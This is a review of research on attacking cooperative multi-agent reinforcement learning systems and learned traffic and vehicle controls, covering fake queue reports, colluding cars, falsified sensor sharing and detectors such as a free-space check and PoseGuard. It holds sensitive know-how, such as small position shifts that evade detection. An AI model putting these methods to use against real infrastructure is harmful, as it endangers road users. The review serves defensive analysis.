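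An attacker can also mislead all the agents at once by changing how an object looks, for example by making something worthless resemble a valuable target. Lu, Liu and colleagues study this attack in *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Every agent receives the same false impression, or a closely related one, so cross-checking their readings would reveal little. This attacker has less freedom than one who falsifies each agent's readings separately, but did comparable damage in the paper's numerical examples. Those examples are small enough to solve exactly, however, and the attacker in them knows every agent's optimal policy.

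### A hostile participant with no false readings

An attacker who controls one participant can mislead the others through its real behaviour. Their sensors report that behaviour correctly, so checks on sensors or data links cannot stop the attack. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains such a participant without access to the victims' parameters or the ability to alter their sensor readings. For training, the attacker needs a simulator in which to practise against the team, with access to the true state and a measure of success. Once deployed, the hostile agent uses only its own observations.

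During training, one network learns to predict how each victim responds to the hostile agent. A second learned program picks, for each victim, an action that would hurt the team in the long run. The hostile agent earns extra reward for making those actions more likely, so it learns to lead the victims into a joint failure, which is more harmful than simply changing what they do.

The researchers tested this on ten e-puck2 robots, small wheeled machines that had learned to gather in one place. They ran each attack ten times in an indoor arena. Under four earlier attack methods, the hostile robot moved away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new method, it lured one robot away from the group to join it. This is rare physical evidence that one participant can mislead a learned team, although the harm was small because most of the team could still gather. In simulation, the new method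 did more damage than the competing methods in 10 of 12 tasks. It made StarCraft units arrive in two separate groups and spread their fire over different enemies.

*CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several hostile team members who share their observations. In one version, the hostile members act normally except when an attack would be most effective, which should make them harder to identify from their behaviour. The tests cover only four StarCraft maps.

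How exposed a system is to a hostile participant depends on who can join it. Anyone may drive among automated vehicles on a public road, or fly a drone near someone else's. Outsiders can't simply join a city's traffic signals or a utility's voltage controllers, so an attacker would first have to hijack one of the operator's own devices.

### False messages between agents

When agents exchange readings or learned signals, an attacker can also target those messages. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) distinguish altering a genuine message in transit from injecting a new one, and study alteration. Their attacker has full white-box knowledge but changes only some of the messages that reach a single agent. It uses gradients to estimate which message, recipient and moment would give a change the greatest effect.

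This targeting did more harm than existing methods in 15 of 30 simulated scenarios, by an average of 42% in those 15. It was generally more effective against agents that shared their complete observations than against agents that had learned to send signals from a small fixed set. Standen and colleagues also found that some teams did better under attack than without it. They infer that these teams were not well trained, which makes the measured damage an unreliable guide to how a well-trained team would fare.

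An attacker who has eavesdropped on a team can corrupt its messages without knowing the policy's parameters. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker has recorded the team's observations, messages and actions. The attacker trains surrogate policies from the recording and then learns which bits of each 16-bit message to flip. Because the attacker doesn't know the reward, it treats the team's usual behaviour as good and tries to drive the agents away from it. Both training steps happen offline, without trials on the real team that might attract attention.

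In a simulated chase, random bit flips in the pursuers' messages had almost no effect, however many there were, because each pursuer could also see the prey when close enough. Flips chosen by an attacker still did harm. An agent's own sensors can therefore protect it from accidental corruption of its messages without protecting it from deliberate falsification.

Wu and colleagues then tried the attack on physical robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory testbed. Averaged over three tasks, it cut reward by 201% relative to flipping the same number of bits at random. This percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero, so it shows that the choice of bits matters a great deal, but not how badly the robots failed. The attacker also needs every agent's current observation during the attack. Wu and colleagues suggest shadowing the robots to get it, which is easier in an arena than across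 a city.

### How far results from games carry over

Foraging, warehouse and StarCraft simulations are useful for comparing attackers because researchers can give each one different knowledge and run the same task thousands of times. But the simulations leave out most of the path from a sensor to a physical effect. A foraging agent receives 15 or 18 numbers directly from the game. There is no detector that could miss a vehicle, no software that rejects implausible jumps and no independent safety layer.

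Another problem with StarCraft is that agents could often win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, because battles on a given map always began with the same units in the same positions. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained blind teams that received only each agent's identity number and the time step. On several maps these teams won as often as teams with full observations, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four maps.

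Blind teams did well on at least three of the four StarCraft maps that Chen and colleagues used, and on two of the six that Andam and colleagues used. False readings on these maps do not deprive the team of anything it needs to win. The team loses because of how its network reacts to strange inputs, and a designer could remove that weakness by removing the inputs. This would not work for a drone that has to avoid another aircraft, because the drone needs those inputs.

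Three of the other maps that Andam and colleagues used come from Ellis and colleagues' revised benchmark, which varies the units and starting positions so that memorised moves fail. Misalign nearly matched the white-box attack on one of these maps but failed to beat the imitation attack on another. The main finding therefore does not depend only on the flawed maps.

Agents that train together develop arbitrary habits, which *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) describes as efficient but brittle with unfamiliar partners. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) treats such habits as a sign that the benchmark may be badly posed. A hostile participant is also unfamiliar, so any newcomer that behaved oddly might do some of the same harm in a game. The robot test more convincingly separates the effect of the attack from that of odd behaviour, because the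 robots under the four earlier methods also behaved oddly but lured nobody away.

Teams can also fail without an attacker. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) compare the agents' estimates of the reward they can still earn. Agents that trained on a shared reward should roughly agree, so a large gap suggests that they are about to fail to coordinate. In most of the configurations the researchers tested, starting positions with such a gap exposed more failures than positions chosen by standard testing methods. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a breakdown in cooperation alone that someone has falsified a reading.

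Results can also depend on details unrelated to the attack. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, team size or random seed. In the experiments by Li and colleagues on robots, traffic and grid voltage, training settings mattered more than the choice of learning algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks, and better settings raised robustness by 34.8% on average. An attack that defeats a team trained with default settings may do less damage to a carefully tuned one. Some lessons from StarCraft reverse in these more realistic tasks, where sharing one policy did not improve results as it had in the game.

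## Traffic signals that learn from vehicle and detector data

Most traffic signals follow timing rules written by engineers. A fixed-time signal repeats one plan regardless of traffic, and an actuated signal extends or ends a green when its detectors register vehicles. A learned signal replaces these rules with a policy learned through trial and error. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, note that safety and cost rule out trial and error on real streets, so training takes place in a simulator.

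### From a queue to a green light

The policy usually takes only a few numbers as input. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) simulates a junction with eight lanes, using the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each lane. Induction loops, cameras and radar can all estimate these values. Vehicles can also supply the data by radioing their positions to a roadside receiver. Unlike a loop, which responds to metal on the road, the receiver registers only what somebody has transmitted.

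The policy uses those 16 numbers to pick a *phase*, a set of movements that can have a green light together because their paths do not conflict. It chooses one of this junction's eight phases every 10 seconds, and each change of phase begins with three seconds of yellow. Because the policy can only choose from these phases, even a false reading cannot lead it to give two crossing streams a green light at the same time.

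Huang and colleagues restrict their policy to adjusting the length of the next green, while the phases keep the fixed order that drivers expect. In one version, the policy can add or subtract 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds per cycle, within a minimum and a maximum. They chose small steps for smooth control, but these would also slow an attacker down. Someone faking a queue would need at least four cycles to lengthen a green from 20 seconds to 50. The green would return to normal just as gradually once the readings were accurate again.

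Neighbouring signals affect one another through the traffic, and many designs also give each agent its neighbours' readings. Huang and colleagues tested this sharing in a simulation of five consecutive junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. Peak-hour trips averaged 231 seconds when agents received their neighbours' readings and 243 seconds when they received only their own, compared with 266 under MaxPressure, a simple rule based on queue lengths, and 384 under a fixed-time plan. But with shared readings, a falsified count at the middle junction would reach three agents instead of one.

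### Traffic-R1 and its human approvers

Signals can also coordinate by exchanging written messages. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to do this, first on 3,000 decisions that traffic experts had checked, then by reinforcement learning on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. In simulation, half the junctions act first and send messages to their neighbours, which then act. The messages mattered for tasks that span several junctions, such as clearing a route for an emergency vehicle, but were not decisive in ordinary traffic.

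Traffic-R1 is also in service, helping to manage ten junctions that serve over 55,000 drivers a day in an unnamed large Chinese city. Zou and colleagues' headline claim is that average queues fell by more than 5%. In a six-week trial, the model and human operators controlled the signals in alternate weeks, and the researchers compared weekday evening peaks. The average queue was 9.3% shorter under Traffic-R1 and the maximum queue 4.4% shorter. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because each side had only about three weeks and the comparison was with manual control rather than a well-tuned adaptive system.

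Traffic-R1 normally drafts signal timing plans in advance, using a separate program's forecast of the next day's traffic based on 30 days of records. Experts at the traffic authority approve each plan before use. Traffic-R1 adjusts signals live only during incidents, under supervision. A false queue reading at 5 p.m. would therefore not change that evening's routine plan. To manipulate the signals, an attacker would have to distort the records used for the forecast or fake an incident without the supervisor noticing.

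The simulated comparisons with rival learned controllers need checking before anyone relies on them. Zou and colleagues report average travel times for CoLight, an established design, on five traffic datasets, both after training on the same data and after training on different data. The reported times are longer by exactly 200, 200, 250, 200 and 100 seconds, to two decimal places, after training on different data. Separate simulation runs would be very unlikely to produce such round differences. The field trial does not depend on these figures, and Zou and colleagues repeated the deployment claims when they published the work at a conference in July 2026.

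### Other live systems

VivaCity, a British company, has let a policy trained by reinforcement learning control live traffic lights directly and continuously, according to its own account in Highways News, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. In simulation, the policy cut waiting times across six junctions by 45% compared with conventional control. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital programme, describes live trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester and later ones in Cambridge and Peterborough. The Cambridge trial used a stronger baseline, a recalibrated version of an older adaptive system called MOVA. Journey times for motor traffic were similar under both systems, though the new sensors detected pedestrians and cyclists better. It is unclear whether neighbouring junctions had learned to coordinate.

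Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口* (2026) describes software that has managed signals at 62 junctions in Beijing's Chaoyang district since June. Average delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15%. The five cooperating "agents" described by the supplier divide up the tasks of diagnosis, optimisation and control, rather than each controlling a junction. The software uses roadside video and data from navigation services, so one false traffic jam in a navigation service's data might affect many signals. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯* (2026) describes a different system at 19 junctions in Haidian district, which uses cameras and lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds. Neither article mentions reinforcement learning.

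A signal can also use AI without a learned policy. In San Anselmo, California, a controller at one busy junction tracks road users and runs up to ten traffic simulations a second, then selects the best of the allowed plans. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports a fall of about 30% in time spent in traffic there. Such a controller would also respond to a falsely detected vehicle.

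The clearest example of a team of learned agents controlling a live road sets speed limits rather than traffic lights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based…*, describe 67 agents that have been in service since March 2024 on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Each agent controls the signs on one overhead gantry, and all run the same policy. Every 30 seconds, an agent receives speed and occupancy readings from two radar sensors and the limit chosen by the next agent downstream. It then picks a limit between 30 and 70 mph. In training, each agent had its own reward, based partly on slowing traffic smoothly in step with its neighbours. The team is therefore cooperative in a looser sense than one with a single shared reward.

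An early comparison attributed a 26% lower crash rate to the system. A later evaluation, summarised in USDOT's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), put the reduction at 14%. Both compare the road's crash rate with its own earlier rate, so other changes over the period may account for part of the reduction. The project is also meant to manage signals on nearby roads, but Tennessee Department of Transportation's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* lists that part as not yet launched.

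Teams of learned traffic signals have mostly been confined to simulation. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, modelled a road in Coral Gables, Florida, using the city's traffic data. Their agents cut average delay by 4.9% to 19.9% compared with actuated signals, depending on the time of day. The "real-world" in the title refers to the data, and the agents controlled no actual lights. A study of Toronto's Sheppard Avenue was also a simulation, in which total time spent fell by up to 19%, according to USDOT's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026).

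*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) attributes part of the gap between research and deployment to the many studies that simplify signal timings and do too little testing under changing demand. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues found that agents trained on one fixed pattern of turning traffic did worse than the fixed-time plan when moved from peak to off-peak hours.

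### One junction, one false queue

Saleh and colleagues tested what happens when a learned signal relies on vehicle reports and some are false. Their simulation uses the layout and traffic of a real junction in Cologne. The attacker is a vehicle or transmitter on one of the four approaches. It can add imaginary vehicles to that approach's two lanes, but it cannot hide real vehicles or alter reports from the other approaches. The table gives the average wait per vehicle across the junction.

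| Attacker | Up to 10 false vehicles per lane | Up to 20 per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Always reports the largest queue allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Uses a surrogate policy, sees only its own approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Uses a surrogate policy, sees every approach | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| White-box, can only add vehicles to its own approach | 17.0 s | – |
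| White-box, can raise or lower any reading | 56.4 s | – |

The two white-box results come from a separate set of runs, in which the surrogate attack scored 16.4 seconds. An attacker who knew nothing about the policy and always reported the longest queue did as much harm as one who knew all its parameters, so keeping the policy secret would not have reduced the harm. The damage rose to 56 seconds only when the attacker could alter every reading in either direction, which a transmitter on one approach could not do. The weakness is therefore in the reporting channel, because the damage depended on which readings the attacker could change.

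The policy's behaviour under attack supports the same conclusion. In StarCraft, altered observations made units wander away from a fight. Here the policy responded as a good signal should to a long queue, giving the attacker's approach green 66% of the time instead of 46% and changing phase less often. Waits on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. Waits on the attacker's approach fell by only half a second, so a driver would have little selfish reason to try this at a junction that already worked well.

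The policy in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. When Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, the surrogate attack with ten false vehicles per lane raised the average wait to 11.9 seconds. Even under the worst realistic attack, the learned signal had shorter waits than the fixed-time plan, which averaged 38.9 seconds without an attack. But a fixed-time plan is a weak standard, and the paper gives no figure for an actuated signal. In a city that already has good actuated control, a learned signal under attack might perform worse than the existing signals.

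Some junctions already have equipment to receive vehicle reports. Kurrant's *City Of Manchester Activates Smart Traffic Signals* describes connected-vehicle equipment that went live at 22 junctions in Manchester, New Hampshire, in August 2026. But having a receiver does not mean that a learned policy depends on it, and a junction that also has loops or cameras can compare a reported queue with a detected one. The attack also assumes that a single node can supply the count for a whole approach, or that one transmitter can pass as several vehicles. Whether it can depends on how the system authenticates messages, which a later section covers.

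A study of a single junction also cannot show how harm spreads through a network. Giving three approaches too little green time might reduce traffic at downstream junctions or build queues that block upstream ones. Saleh and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Thirty cars in Monaco

An earlier paper, *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021), simulated 493 vehicles and a network of 30 signals on the streets of Monaco. The signals ran MA2C, the method from *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control*, in which neighbouring agents share information. Thirty of the vehicles colluded to shorten their own journeys, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. They learned by trial and error how many to claim at each junction, without access to the signals' policies.

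| Behaviour of the 30 vehicles | Their average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Each always claims to be ten vehicles | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Each learns how many to claim | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

The trained group cut its waiting time by 92.5%. The other vehicles waited about 62% longer, and their journeys took 13.3% longer. In total, the other vehicles lost about 17 seconds for every second the group saved. The other vehicles' results varied widely between runs, so the difference between 37.6 and 40.9 seconds means little.

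Qu and colleagues suggest updating the signals' policies often, because an attacker could need at least a year in real traffic to complete 1,000 rounds of practice. But frequent updates would offer little protection, because the group got most of the benefit of the learned lie by always claiming to be ten vehicles, which takes no practice. A crude lie was also nearly as effective as a learned one in Cologne.

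The test covered 30 signals but did not measure how a false reading spreads from one to the next, because the colluding cars drove through the network and misled one junction after another directly. To isolate the spread, researchers would have to falsify readings at one junction and measure the extra delay at junctions that received only true readings. They could then run the test with and without shared observations to separate the effect of the data link from the effect of the traffic.

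Later attacks have also targeted networks. Saleh and colleagues list one by Liu, Yu, Su and Ma (2025), which injects false vehicle trajectories across a network of signals, and one by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), which attacks a team of trained agents only at critical moments. Saleh and colleagues rebuilt the core of each attack for their single junction. The first did about as much harm as their own surrogate attack. The second acted on only 4% of steps and caused no measurable delay, perhaps because it had not been tuned for that junction. These single-junction results are little evidence of what the original attacks can do to a network.

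### What a conflict monitor can stop

A conflict monitor in the roadside cabinet checks the power supplied to the lamps. If two crossing streams have green at once, it overrides the controller and typically sets the lights flashing. It needs no traffic data, so a falsely reported queue cannot affect it. Learned signals can have a similar check in software. Müller, Rangras and colleagues built one into LemgoRL, a simulation of the German town of Lemgo described in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021). The check is a separate logic unit that ensures the policy's choices comply with safety rules and regulations.

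A correctly configured monitor should therefore stop crossing streets from getting green at the same time. It would not have reacted to the Cologne attack, which used only legal greens and did harm by giving the wrong street too much time.

Suppose one lane gets 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle and releases a car every two seconds. It can clear 15 cars per cycle, which is enough if 12 arrive. If a falsely reported queue elsewhere cuts its green to 20 seconds, it clears only 10, and its queue grows by two cars per cycle. At 7 metres per car, the queue would fill a 100-metre block in about 11 minutes. Cars would then back up into the junction behind and block traffic there even when it has a green light. If this happens around a loop of streets, it causes gridlock. A maximum green time ensures that every approach gets a turn, but that turn may still be too short for the traffic arriving.

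An ambulance could be caught in the same queue. Many signals can give emergency vehicles priority, but a green light does not clear a blocked road at once, and somebody might also falsify the priority request. Human operators could intervene if they noticed that the delay was unusual and had a source of information other than the false reports.

A safety rule on the Nashville speed signs can limit the effect of one kind of false reading and spread the effect of another. The speed limit may fall by no more than 10 mph from one gantry to the next. If a false report of slow traffic led one gantry to show 30, the three before it could show at most 40, 50 and 60, so a single reading would lower the limit along about a mile and a half of clear road. The rule also errs towards caution if a sensor inside a real queue falsely reports free-flowing traffic, because it would keep that sensor's gantry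 at 40 or below as long as the next one showed 30. Another rule keeps the highest and lowest limits close to the measured traffic speed, but it uses the same radar data as the policy, so it would not catch a false measurement.

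## Road vehicles that share sensor data or follow a shared policy

A false report from a vehicle can make a traffic signal waste green time. Another car that relies on the report may brake on a clear road or fail to brake for a real obstacle. Some experimental cars pool their sensor data, and others take speed targets from a common server. Robotaxis drive mainly on their own sensors but run copies of the same software, so they can fail together without exchanging any data. None of these vehicles were trained to drive as a team. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and colleagues, 2025) reviews designs that do train vehicles together, and lists the gap between simulation and real roads among the problems that still hinder deployment.

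### How cars pool their sensor data

A car's lidar cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but the lidar of a car coming the other way may be able to. In *collaborative perception*, nearby cars send one another sensor data, and each car merges what it receives with its own. They can do this at three stages of processing:

- **Raw data.** Each car sends its lidar points, the positions at which its laser pulses hit something. The receiving car adds them to its own points and searches the combined set for objects. This keeps the most detail but needs the most bandwidth.
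- **Features.** Each car runs the first layers of a neural network on its own points and sends the result, a grid of numbers that summarises each patch of ground. The receiving car's network combines the grids and then detects objects.
- **Object lists.** Each car detects objects by itself and sends only their positions and sizes. The receiving car merges the lists and removes duplicates.

From then on, each car works alone. A tracker links the objects detected at one moment to those detected at the next, a predictor estimates where each object is heading, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer. A false object in the car's path can make it stop, and a missing one can let it pull out in front of traffic. If a real object appears slightly out of place, the predictor may predict a lane change that isn't happening.

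In collaborative perception, the networks that detect objects are learned, but the planner may be rule-based. Attacks on these systems therefore show how a false observation spreads through a shared channel, but provide little evidence of how jointly trained policies would respond to it.

### Cars that appear and vanish

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one of the participating cars but cannot alter what the other cars send. The attacker falsifies the car's data before sending it, so the messages still carry valid credentials, and encryption and checks on the sender's identity do not help.

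An attacker can falsify raw data without knowing how the victim's detection network works. The attack on features is white-box, so it does require that knowledge, but the requirement is easier to meet here than in most of the studies described earlier because every participating car carries a copy of the network. The researchers ran each attack on 300 simulated scenes with three to five connected cars.

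| What the cars share | A false object appeared | A real object vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for a false object was lenient because it counted any overlap between a detected object and the attacker's chosen position as a success. The last row matters most for design. Anyone who can send an object list can add a false object to it, but omitting a real one has almost no effect if an honest car also reports it. Sharing raw data or features removes this protection, because the attacker's data can change how the network interprets everyone else's data.

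The researchers also drove three lidar-equipped Lincoln cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for vehicle tests, and recorded eight scenes. They later applied the attacks to the recordings and ran Baidu's Apollo driving software on the altered data. In one scene, a false vehicle appeared to be crossing the path of a car turning right. It was present in 76% of the lidar scans over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the car. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle from a car that was pulling out of a parking space. The vehicle reappeared in the last five of 50 scans, too late for Apollo to avoid a collision.

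### A detector based on free space

To detect such attacks, Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each car share a second, simpler map that labels the ground as free, occupied or unknown. The detector raises an alarm if the merged data show a car on ground that an honest vehicle has labelled free, or if they lack a moving object that the maps contain. The attacker can also send a false map, but this has little effect where an honest car has a clear view. In the simulated scenes, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

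The paper's main result is that the detector found 91.5% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Detection rates for the individual attacks in the table are lower, from 80.8% to 83.8%, with false-alarm rates between 2.0% and 5.6%. The detector caught every case of an older attack that fills the scene with dozens of false objects, but that attack is easy to notice. A little over 80% is therefore a safer summary of the detection rate.

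Timing also matters, because two cars that scan a moving object at different moments will record it in different positions. When the researchers delayed about half of the lidar scans by a tenth of a second, the detector found about 60% of false objects instead of 80%. These figures include false objects caused by ordinary detection mistakes as well as by attacks.

In the recorded scenes, the detector raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 21 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. The warning could therefore prevent a collision, but only if the car responded almost at once and its software could determine whether to trust the object or ignore it.

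### Moving a real car by half a metre

The free-space check works because a false car occupies several square metres of empty road. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, evade the check by shifting the apparent position of a real car. If a car four metres long appears half a metre to one side, it covers about two square metres of ground that should be free, which is below the detector's threshold of about 2.7 square metres.

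An error this small would hardly matter in a single scan, but the tracker and predictor can enlarge it. In the study, shifts of up to half a metre per scan, repeated over three scans, produced about 1.4 metres of tracking error. The predictor turned this into an average error of roughly three to five metres in the car's expected path, enough to place a car from the next lane in front of the victim. The same method can make a real obstacle appear to be out of the way.

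The attack targets cars that share features. Its headline figure of over 90% is for detection errors in single scans, with shifts of half a metre to two metres. In simulated data, the detected car moved closer to the attacker's chosen position in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the victim's network, and overlapped that position by more than half in 75% to 94%. In data recorded by real vehicles, the figures were 85.5% and 76%.

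The other headline figure, unsafe behaviour in up to half of scenarios, comes from simulated traffic and needs more careful interpretation. The researchers counted a scenario as dangerous if the victim's software predicted that the other car would come within three metres, which they expected would trigger emergency braking. The scenarios were replays, so the victim could not brake, and all began with the two cars within ten metres of each other. In simulated traffic, between 19% and 50% of scenarios met the definition, depending on the victim's network and what the attacker knew about its predictor, compared with only 7% to 11% in real-world recordings, or three to five of about 45.

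Zhang, Zhang and Mao then ran the attack in a driving simulator in which the victim could react. It caused false braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut the victim's speed by an average of about half within a second. In 4 of 10 tests with a partly blocked lane, the victim braked late. In the worst case, it was a tenth of a second from impact at 22 km/h. These runs are better evidence of physical danger than the replays, but they are few and the speeds quoted are low.

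| Type of test | Objects added or removed (2023) | Objects shifted (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of simulated sensor data | Success in 86–99% of scenes for raw data and features | Predicted near approach in 19–50% |
| Replay of data recorded by real cars | Eight scenes, including a false stop and a collision in the driving software | Predicted near approach in 7–11% |
| Simulator in which the victim reacts | Not reported | False braking in 9 of 12 runs, late braking in 4 of 10 |
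| Real car driven under attack | None | None |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the free-space detector found only 5% to 13% of the small shifts. An alarm that went off at random would find 5%. Two detectors that compare the cars' whole feature grids found at most 9%, because the attack alters less than 0.04% of the grid.

A new detector, PoseGuard, compares the cars' features around each nearby object that could affect the victim's next move. It found 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half in the real-world recordings. However, it mainly detects that the attacker has strengthened the false features to outweigh the genuine ones. When the attacker didn't strengthen them, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of attacks in the single-scan tests, though fewer of those attacks succeeded.

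The shifted car is close enough for the victim's own lidar to detect, so a simpler defence, in principle, is for the victim to trust its own sensors for such objects and use shared data only for hidden ones. Zhang, Zhang and Mao regard this as an unsolved problem, because a car must know reliably which areas its own sensors cover. They tested only academic software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

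### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Cars can also cooperate on speed. In dense traffic, one driver who brakes a little too hard can start a wave of stopping and starting that travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and drives more steadily can absorb part of the wave. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of US universities, tested this near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022, on the motorway that later received the speed-limit signs controlled by a learned policy.

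Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* mentions 100 Nissan Rogues in the fleet, while INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research, also lists Toyota and Cadillac models and several control methods. The learned controller ran on the Nissans (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). More than 80 Nissans used it on the Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 did on the Friday, each with a human driver.

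Jang and colleagues trained the policy as a single agent, although 100 cars later ran it. In the simulator, one automated car followed a recorded speed pattern with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The reward favoured low fuel use across the group, smooth driving and speeds close to a target. The cars on the road did not communicate with one another but were linked through a central speed planner, a server that sent them target speeds based on traffic data from the company INRIX. The data were about three minutes old and averaged over 500 to 800 metres of road.

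Each car's policy received as inputs the car's speed and recent acceleration, the target speed, the current cruise-control settings and whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres ahead. Below 60 mph, it also received target speeds for points up to a kilometre down the road. Its only outputs were the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, which still kept the car from getting too close to the one in front by measuring the distance between them, a measurement the policy did not receive.

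Software also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. A false report of a clear road could not have made the policy drive a car into the one ahead, as long as the factory system, an independent safety layer, worked. A false report of a jam could have slowed many cars at once, step by step, down to 20 mph, and the factory system could not have detected that the target speed was wrong. CIRCLES did not test either case.

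Ordinary faults showed how much the cars depended on the server. On the Monday, test cars received only default values from its planner. The planner was offline for about ten minutes on the Wednesday, and on the Thursday it answered slowly or not at all because its calculations had grown too large. GPS errors caused a separate fault. The controller was supposed to work only in westbound traffic and inferred a car's direction from changes in its position. In stationary traffic, small errors could make a westbound car appear to be heading east. The engineers replaced this check with one that matched several recent positions to a map.

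The traffic results are encouraging but preliminary. In simulation, the controller improved fuel economy by about 9% in congested traffic. On the road, cars close behind a controlled car varied their speed less and had lower estimated fuel use than cars further back. They also drove more slowly on average, which could account for some of the fuel saving. Nobody knows how the same traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars, and the only day without them had bad weather.

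Some of the same researchers then worked on the motorway's 67 speed-limit controllers, which, unlike the CIRCLES cars, learned together. In the first six months, the learned policy's choices took effect up to 98% of the time, and safety rules overrode the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy reacted to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay than an earlier system that was not learned. They also published the deployed algorithm, which gives outsiders much of the knowledge needed for a white-box attack, but not access to the roadside radar.

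### Vehicle-to-vehicle exchange in service

The messaging that carmakers have built into ordinary cars is much simpler than collaborative perception. A car broadcasts its position, speed and direction several times a second, and can add a warning about a breakdown or an accident, but it sends no lidar points or features. Like a false entry in an object list, a false message can make the receiving car register a vehicle that does not exist, but it cannot hide one that the car detects for itself.

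In Europe, Volkswagen has fitted vehicle-to-vehicle radio as standard to the Golf since the eighth generation went on sale in late 2019. EU member states rejected proposed common technical rules for the technology that year. In the United States, the road-safety regulator proposed in 2017 to make it compulsory but withdrew the proposal in 2023. The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a newer version, based on mobile phone technology, in November 2024. China has promoted that version through pilot projects and named 20 pilot areas in July 2024.

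Two cars can exchange data only if both have the equipment, so if one car in ten has it, about one pair in a hundred can exchange data. Low uptake limits the harm from false messages, but it also leaves few accurate messages to check them against.

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to run an approved system for managing cyber risks from a vehicle's development until after its sale. Manufacturers must assess the risks for each vehicle type, show that they have dealt with them, monitor for attacks and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes false messages and one sender posing as many vehicles. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. China has a similar mandatory standard, which took effect for new types in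 January 2026. The United States does not apply the UN regulation.

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing risks, including false messages, but it sets no minimum score for detecting false data. Approval therefore does not show that a car would detect when a neighbouring vehicle appears half a metre from its true position.

### Robotaxis and failures without an attacker

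The cars in a robotaxi fleet run copies of the same driving software, but they need not have been trained as a team, and each can complete its trip without the others. If one car mishandles a situation, the others will probably mishandle it too, because they share the same policy. The cars may also rely on the same maps, servers and remote staff.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic signals. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, in some places blocking other vehicles, and the company suspended its service. According to Waymo, its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and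 cars waited too long for an answer.

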